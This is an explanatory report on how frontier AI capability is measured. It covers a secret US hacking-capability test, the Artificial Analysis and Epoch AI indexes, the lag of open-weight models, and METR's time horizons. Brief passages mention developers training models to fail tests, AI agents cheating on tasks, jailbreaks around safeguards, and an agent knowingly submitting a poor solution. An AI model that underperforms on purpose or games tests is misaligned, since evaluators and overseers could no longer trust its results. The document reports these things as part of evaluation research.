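Outsiders also can't learn much from the results. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. But neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department, used to publish reports on models, but officials have told it to pause the reports while they implement the order, according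 to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What the testers have to fix

In the notation for scores used earlier, a capability threshold covers a model when

S(M, H, b, t) ≥ θ

where θ is the threshold. The testers must choose the tasks, the harness H, the budget b and the threshold θ before they can classify any model M. The order specifies none of these.

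Suppose one task is to break into a practice network. A model without tools can only describe how it would do so. With a shell, a port scanner and a way to save notes, the same model might succeed. The testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A model that refuses to attack anything scores zero. That score shows that the safeguards worked in this test, but it doesn't measure what the model could do after a jailbreak.

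The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take two invented models. P has a 10% chance on every task. Q has a 20% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The expected share of tasks that each solves is:

| Attempts per task | Model P | Model Q |
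|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |

With a threshold of 50%, neither model qualifies after one attempt, and P qualifies after seven. Q never qualifies, however many attempts it gets, because half of the tasks are beyond it. A tester who allows only one attempt cannot tell the two models apart. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are seldom fully independent, and extra attempts would usually help less than the formula implies.

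The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attack. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can try thousands of times in private and needs only one success, but someone breaking into a bank's network may alert its staff with the first failure. A test that allows many attempts would be realistic for the private search but exaggerate the danger to the bank.

The testers also can't choose a sensible budget until they have decided whom they are worried about, because a foreign intelligence service can pay for far longer runs than a lone criminal can.

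### Why a developer can't predict the result

A developer can test its own model for hacking ability, but it can't tell from the result whether the model is above the government's threshold. Suppose the model scores 10% with one attempt per task, as for P in the table, and the threshold is 50%. The model is well below the threshold if the government also allows one attempt, but above it if the government allows seven. The developer would need to know the threshold, the harness, the budget and roughly how hard the tasks are. Under the compute laws, the developer could estimate its position from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data.

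The good reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the test tasks. A developer that had the tasks could train its model on them, or train the model to fail them. The tasks might also reveal weaknesses in real software that the NSA knows about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The government could publish the type of harness, the number of attempts, the budget and a few retired tasks while keeping the live ones classified. Publishing the threshold would be a little riskier because developers could aim just below it, but they can do that with a compute threshold too.

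The order does let developers ask whether a model in development qualifies, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". But at the August meeting officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. By then a developer has paid for the training run and may have promised customers a release date.

Asking is also easier for companies that already know the process. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that officials did not invite in August still don't know what it contains. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that these companies may not volunteer because they know too little about it. A voluntary scheme would then miss capable models built outside the large companies.

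### The case for and against capability-based definitions

The government chose secrecy, but a capability-based law could work without it. The strongest argument for such a law is that a model's capabilities indicate danger more directly than the amount of computation does. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 AI order.

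Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* makes the fullest argument for replacing compute thresholds. When Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, no model on the market had passed it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even so, New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, as has a draft federal law.

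Maldonado also lists ways to make a strong model without a large training run. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. A capability test would catch a dangerous distilled model without a special rule for distillation.

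Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, in consultation with companies, to write a "dynamic" definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks and to update it regularly. Trump's order already has a capability test that officials can update. Maldonado's version would improve on it by having a basis in legislation, covering more than hacking and giving the work to a civilian body that has published its results before. CAISI would still have to choose the harness, number of attempts and budget.

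Maldonado also wants the category to stay small and to contain the models that pose exceptional risks. These aims can conflict, as they do for compute thresholds. If five models can break into a power company's network this year and 50 can next year, a threshold based on that ability would cover all 50. To keep the category at five, CAISI would have to raise the threshold, and 45 models with the same dangerous ability would lose the label.

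Any capability test, published or not, has two further drawbacks. A developer can't know its duties when it commits money to a training run, because there is no model to test yet. And a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. A better harness built a year after release could push a model over the threshold, but the government's 30 days of access will have ended by then, and the order sets no schedule for retesting released models.

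## Autumn 2026: rankings that named different leading models

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, showed the model in fourth place out of six on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 61.2 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 65.7. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, reported that Astra had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes are composite rankings, which combine the results of many tests into one score per model. They use different tests and combine the results differently, so they can rank different models first without either being wrong.

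### Six days on the Artificial Analysis index

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and publishes the results. Willison (2026), in *10 posts tagged “gpt-6-astra”*, quoted its launch-day assessment, which gave Astra a score of 61, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points less than Fable 5.1. This agrees with OpenAI's table. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of its index, with Fable 5.1 still first and Astra now second. On 9 September, with version 4.3 in use, it reported that the two models were tied at 53. It publishes scores as whole numbers, so one may still have been ahead by a fraction of a point.

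Astra caught up because the tests in the index changed. Artificial Analysis had held back updates during a run of model launches, then decided that the index needed harder tasks immediately. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92% and 96%. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

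Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on some of the new tests. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, Astra scored 33.2% to Fable 5.1's 26.2%. The test has a weight of 10%, so that difference is worth 0.7 index points. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks done through a computer's command line, was worth another 0.7 to Astra in version 4.3. But Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, a third new test, which has a weight of 15%. Much of the remaining change probably came from dropping or reducing the weight of older tests on which Fable 5.1 had been ahead.

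### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis published the weights for version 4.3, and its methodology page gives those for version 5.0.1, in use since November:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work on business projects with thousands of files | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Operate simulated business software | 5% | 5% |
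| GDPval-AA | Produce professional documents | 10% | – |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete jobs through a command line | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Write scientific programs | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific jobs through a command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Solve physics research problems | 10% | 10% (harder set) |
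| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer difficult academic questions | 10% | 10% (new selection) |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without inventing any | 15% | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long texts | 5% | – |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and uses the same harness for every model on a given test, so this is a locked-harness comparison. Tool access varies by test. On AA-Briefcase, the model can run code for up to 500 rounds but has no internet access. On GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and the academic questions, it has no tools. An index score therefore combines how well a model answers without tools with how well it performs as part of an agent system.

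Some test scores must be converted before they can enter the average. On AA-Briefcase, AI models compare two models' work, and the results become an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore 5% of the scale, and because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, that lead adds 0.75 points to the index. A different divisor would make the same lead count for more or less.

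A model's score depends heavily on its reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis lists each setting separately, and its page on Astra gives scores from 43 at low effort to 57 at maximum. Those scores use a later version of the index than the one behind the September tie. The headline figure is usually the maximum-effort score, while OpenAI's launch table uses the best result at any effort setting.

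Fable's entries are also labeled "with fallback". Anthropic's safeguards make the model refuse some requests, and a tester can either count these refusals as failures or pass the requests to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis passed them on. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, when the earlier Fable 5 was tested, Claude Opus 4.8 took over roughly 8% of the index's tasks this way. The score therefore reflects the combined results of two models, which is what a customer with the same setup would get.

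Even a single test can give different margins. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 2.1 points (57.9% to 55.8%), while Artificial Analysis found a lead of 7.1 points (59.1% to 52.0%). Artificial Analysis also ranks agent systems in a separate Coding Agent Index. In that index, Astra running in OpenAI's Codex scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its overall score of 62 tied with Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code.

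### How two weights can change the leader

Two results from OpenAI's launch table show how much the weights matter. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. An index made of only these two tests would give:

| Weights (AutomationBench / Humanity's Last Exam) | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Leader |
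|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 49.3 | 48.2 | Astra |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 51.9 | 53.8 | Fable 5.1 |

If w is the weight of AutomationBench, Astra leads when its advantage there outweighs its disadvantage on the other test:

10.0w > 7.8(1 − w)

This holds when w is above about 44%. Artificial Analysis gives its version of AutomationBench half the weight of the academic questions, as in the second row. That choice is fine, but someone who wants a model to automate office work could reasonably reverse the weights.

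Test weights can change which model ranks first only when no model wins every test. Choosing the weights then means judging which abilities matter most.

### Why scores from different months don't compare

Under version 4.3, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 53 and its old one, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47, so Astra was six points better. Sol had scored 61 under version 4.1.1 a few days earlier, and comparing that score with Astra's 53 would make Astra look eight points worse.

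Astra's score fell from 61 to 53, then rose to 57 in a later version. Version 5.0, released in October, gave 30% of the total weight to two tests new to the index. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, probably helps Astra against Fable 5.1. Astra leads by 12 points on that test in OpenAI's results, which would equal 1.8 index points at a 15% weight.

Smaller updates can also affect rankings. In August, Artificial Analysis kept the same tests but replaced some of the AI models that grade the answers. It reported that most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. That is more than the two points that separated the joint leaders from Claude Opus 5 in third place in version 4.3.

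Artificial Analysis recalculated its published scores after the August change, so readers could compare the models on its site with one another. But a score from an old article or launch post may not be comparable with a new one, so any quoted score should include the index version as well as the date.

### How Epoch AI estimates capability

Epoch AI designed its index, the ECI, to compare models that took different tests, sometimes years apart. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. The method assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

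expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

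Suppose a model scores 39% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The first result suggests a capability of 140 and the second suggests 150. If the two tests are equally noisy, the estimate will be closer to 150, because a small difference in capability changes the ARC-AGI score much more than the WeirdML score. Each test's weight follows from its slope, its noise and how close the model's score is to the middle of the range; Epoch AI does not set it by hand. Scores near the middle count for more because a near-perfect score reveals little about a model's capability.

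Epoch AI still chooses the tests, and its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older. The tests don't share a common harness, and only some allow tools. For each test, Epoch AI takes the model's best result across effort settings, so the ECI can combine results that no single setting achieved, such as a score at high effort on one test and a score at maximum effort on another.

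The choice of tests can change a model's score by several points. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and explains how a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the underlying method, calls the idea of a single number for capability "over-simplified". A single score is more useful for tracking long-run trends than for deciding between two leading models with different strengths.

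### Did Astra lead the ECI?

Epoch AI's data from 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, can't confirm MindStudio's report. They do show how close the leading models were, as Epoch AI's figures for the top four make clear:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

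Only 1.4 points separate first from fourth, and each interval is about six points wide, so the order of these four models could easily be wrong.

A record ECI score for Astra is plausible. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and on Epoch AI's trend a leading model released on 3 September would score about 165. But a record means only that Astra beat the models already rated. Epoch AI requires at least four suitable test results before it rates a model, and Fable 5.1 was not in the data of 1 September. If Fable 5.1 was still missing when MindStudio wrote, the ECI did not yet include both of the models that tied on the other index.

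Early ECI scores can also change later. Epoch AI estimates all models and tests together, so new results for other models may shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes ECI scores from different months easier to compare than Artificial Analysis scores. Comparisons are still safer when both scores come from the same set of estimates.

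### The November releases

The September tie was soon out of date, because by mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had each replaced the model that had shared first place. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models about an hour afterwards. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

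OpenAI again launched its model with a comparison, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra ran one step below its maximum effort and Fable at its maximum, which if anything favoured Fable. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model.

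The exclusion probably doesn't explain the gap. If Fable scored 60% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have raised its average by only about three points, to 63%, and zeros would have lowered it to about 56%. OpenAI also reported that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one, so Fable 5.2 was about level with OpenAI's September model on this test. But this is only one test, and one of the competitors chose it.

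Other companies do better on other tests. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis ranks Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 Elo points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the test doesn't reliably separate the three. GDPval-AA has not been part of the Intelligence Index since October, so it no longer affects which model leads the index.

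### Four dates for one model

A claim that a model is "at the frontier" can refer to when it finished training, was first used inside the company, was announced or was released to the public. By 1 August, OpenAI had used what it called "an internal version of Astra" to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It announced the model more than a month later, on 3 September, and gave it to a limited set of organisations that day, with wider access over the following days. Training of the internal version must have reached an advanced stage before August, though OpenAI may have kept improving the model until its release.

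In mid-August, the best model in existence was not available to the public. Public rankings can show only the public frontier. The internal frontier, the best model that any laboratory has for its own use, is at least as advanced as the public one and usually more so, because a model becomes useful to its developer before testing and safety work are finished.

Astra launched 33 days after the mathematical results, which is a minimum for that delay. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves about 1.3 points in that time, less than the uncertainty in any leading model's score. The real delay may be much longer, since OpenAI had presumably been using the model before it had ten results to publish.

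Some strong models are never released to the public. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, so outside testers could not rank it independently. Epoch AI has a cybersecurity score for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but no general score.

A public release can also be reversed. In June, Artificial Analysis kept Fable 5 in first place on version 4.1 of its index, with 60 points, while the US government's export controls made the model unavailable. Artificial Analysis noted that Opus 4.8, with 56 points, was the best model people could use.

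### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. An earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags for some abilities, including six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

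In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well and counting the months between the two releases. On the Artificial Analysis index, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores roughly doubles the lag to almost seven months, because the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's ECI of 152.0 was Gemini 3 Pro.

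The lag also changes from one release to the next. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, came out a month after GLM-5.2 and had an ECI of 157.3, which put it 4.4 months behind by the same rule.

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose the best closed model's score jumps from 150 to 158 on 1 March, and an open model scores 151 the next day. The open model is seven points behind, but the lag is only one day because no closed model had reached 151 before 1 March. This may be one reason why the average lag is only four months, even though Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points would take about seven months to make up at 14 points a year.

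Both measures may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests. It also notes, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports, that the comparison leaves out unreleased closed models. If closed models typically spend a month in internal use before release (Astra spent at least that long), each of these lags is a month longer when measured from the internal frontier.

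## METR's time horizon: the frontier as a length of task

An index score such as Astra's 53 has no meaning outside the index. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures models in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The frontier model is the one with the longest horizon, but which model that is can depend on the success rate chosen.

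### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run much faster takes eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

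METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents, with a limit on tokens and time. Each agent now gets six independent runs at every task, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent succeeds by reaching a threshold that represents human performance. METR staff also check for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating.

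Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each agent has two fitted parameters. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 33% chance on a four-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

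The curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The chance of success is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or 30 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that for real models, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the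 rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. In a separate test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take someone who does that work every day less than half an hour.

### Late 2025: a different leader at each success rate

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but METR's first estimates for them show how the choice of success rate can decide the leader:

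| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min |

Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50% and slightly behind at 80%. The two horizons are enough to recover each model's whole curve. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so 4^(1/β) = 10.7 and β is about 0.58. For Codex-Max the ratio is 5.1 and β is about 0.85, so its success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The curves give these chances of success:

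| Length of task for a person | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% |
| 46 minutes | 74% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 28% |

The curves cross at about 46 minutes. Codex-Max has the longer horizon at success rates above about 74%, and Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon below that. Someone with an eight-hour job who can check the result and try again would choose Opus 4.5. Someone handing over hundreds of 15-minute jobs without checking them would get slightly fewer failures from Codex-Max.

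A similar split had occurred a few months earlier. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that before GPT-5 came out, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. GPT-5 then took the lead at both success rates.

These leads are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 at the 50% rate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the estimate for Codex-Max. But Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite contains easy long tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long. The order of two models can therefore be more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest.

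Codex-Max's lead at 80% is weaker evidence because it is only five minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The difference between 27 and 32 minutes is at the edge of this flat region and may reflect almost no difference in ability.

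METR also attributed the low 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 to its flatter curve, which came from doing comparatively well on long tasks. The same curve has to fit both short and long tasks with only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts solving more long tasks, the curve may flatten and the 80% horizon may fall, even though the model is no worse at short tasks. A buyer who cares about 15-minute jobs should look at the success rates on jobs of that length as well as the fitted horizon.

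### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and corrects faults unrelated to the model's ability. Because the harness can differ between models, time horizons rank agent systems rather than models alone. METR's usual harnesses are general-purpose, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put much work into Claude Code and Codex. Sceptics asked whether the models would do much better in those harnesses.

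A METR researcher tested this in February 2026 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct, which runs a simple loop of actions and results much like the one in Codex, and GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and several more compare and rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

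Codex has a better tool for editing files than ReAct. Claude Code runs a simple loop too, but the agent can start more copies of the model to search code or plan next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

The researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, with two small changes. The agent received messages showing how many tokens it had left, and the software retried any model request that timed out. To compare the horizons, the researcher drew bootstrap samples at random from the real results, allowing repeats, and recalculated both horizons for each sample. The share of samples in which a harness has the longer horizon shows how much its result depends on which tasks and runs were in the test.

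| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | Token budget | Samples won by the developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5, the result is practically a tie. For GPT-5, Triframe won about 85% of the samples, which favours METR's harness but isn't statistically significant. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each developer's harness was compared with the METR harness that seemed better for that model.

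To check whether technical faults had held back Claude Code and Codex, the researcher read runs on tasks where they did much worse than METR's harnesses. The researcher rescored correct answers that the scoring software had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks, and reviewed runs that an AI scanner had flagged for possible cheating.

The runs also showed that a harness built for one setting can work badly in another. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to the user and an offer of further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a limited number of queries, it several times used up most of them with an automatic script that failed to print the answers. METR's main explanation for the results is that people normally correct Claude Code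 and Codex as they work, whereas in METR's tests the agent works alone. The tasks may also differ from those that users bring to these products.

Too small a token budget could have hidden an advantage, so the researcher plotted how each agent's horizon would have changed with a lower token limit, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising near the limit of 8 million tokens, which suggested that the agent might have needed more. The researcher ran it again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

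METR also cautioned that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and that instructions not to give up early might have improved results moderately. It noted too that it had tested the ordinary GPT-5, and that OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex might work much better in Codex. The researcher doubted that this would more than double the horizon. But even a doubling would matter for ranking, since GPT-5's horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 18 minutes, slightly under half that of Opus 4.5.

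Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements from the developers' harnesses either. METR concluded that the difference probably isn't huge for other recent models. That conclusion applies to well-made harnesses on METR's own tasks. The effects have been much larger on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3 and GAIA.

### How revised tasks changed old estimates

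Like an index score, a time horizon can change when the tests do. METR (2026) introduced a revised suite in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, and measured 14 models again. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat on them. The total rose from 170 to 228. The 50% horizons of some models changed considerably:

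| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min |

The new tasks changed the gaps between these five models but not their order. The second version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the first on the original suite, but only 3% longer on the revised suite. Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's on the original suite and one and a half times as long on the revised suite.

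The revision also made recent progress look faster. On the original suite, the leading models' horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. On the revised suite, they had doubled every 131 days, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

When METR revised the tasks, it also changed the software that runs the tests, but this mattered less. It ran three models on the revised tasks with the old and new software, and the horizons were almost the same (116 and 119 minutes for o3, for example). On the original tasks, though, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. METR took this as evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its instructions.

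METR made another change on 3 March 2026, correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. In February it had put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and by 5 March the estimate was about 12. The figure for Opus 4.5 also fell again. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October gave a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4. A quoted horizon therefore needs a version and a date, as a score on the Artificial Analysis index does.

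The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may rest on only a few attempts or on an estimate. It also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because making every task 40% longer would raise every model's horizon by 40% without changing the trend or the ranking. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

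### A suite without enough long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. METR began to run out of the harder tasks in early 2026. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The revised suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

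Suppose a model has the same β as Codex-Max and succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then about 26 hours. If it succeeds on 70% instead, the horizon is 43 hours. With only 31 long tasks, three more successes would be enough to cause this change. The estimated horizon also depends on β, because few tasks are long enough to show where success falls to 50%.

METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the number literally, partly because the completion times for so many of the long tasks were guesses. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader from two months earlier. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but nobody could tell whether progress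 had sped up as much as the chart implied.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. "At least" probably reflects a warning METR added to its results page the same day, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The interval extends well below 16 hours, so the true horizon could still be shorter. The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, so the horizons alone don't establish how much better the newer model was.

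Metavert found that the results page had not been updated again by early October. It therefore lacked Astra and Fable 5.1, which tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also missing. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. It covers public models and concludes that the abilities that could speed up AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Its new version of the time-horizon chart includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary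 of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

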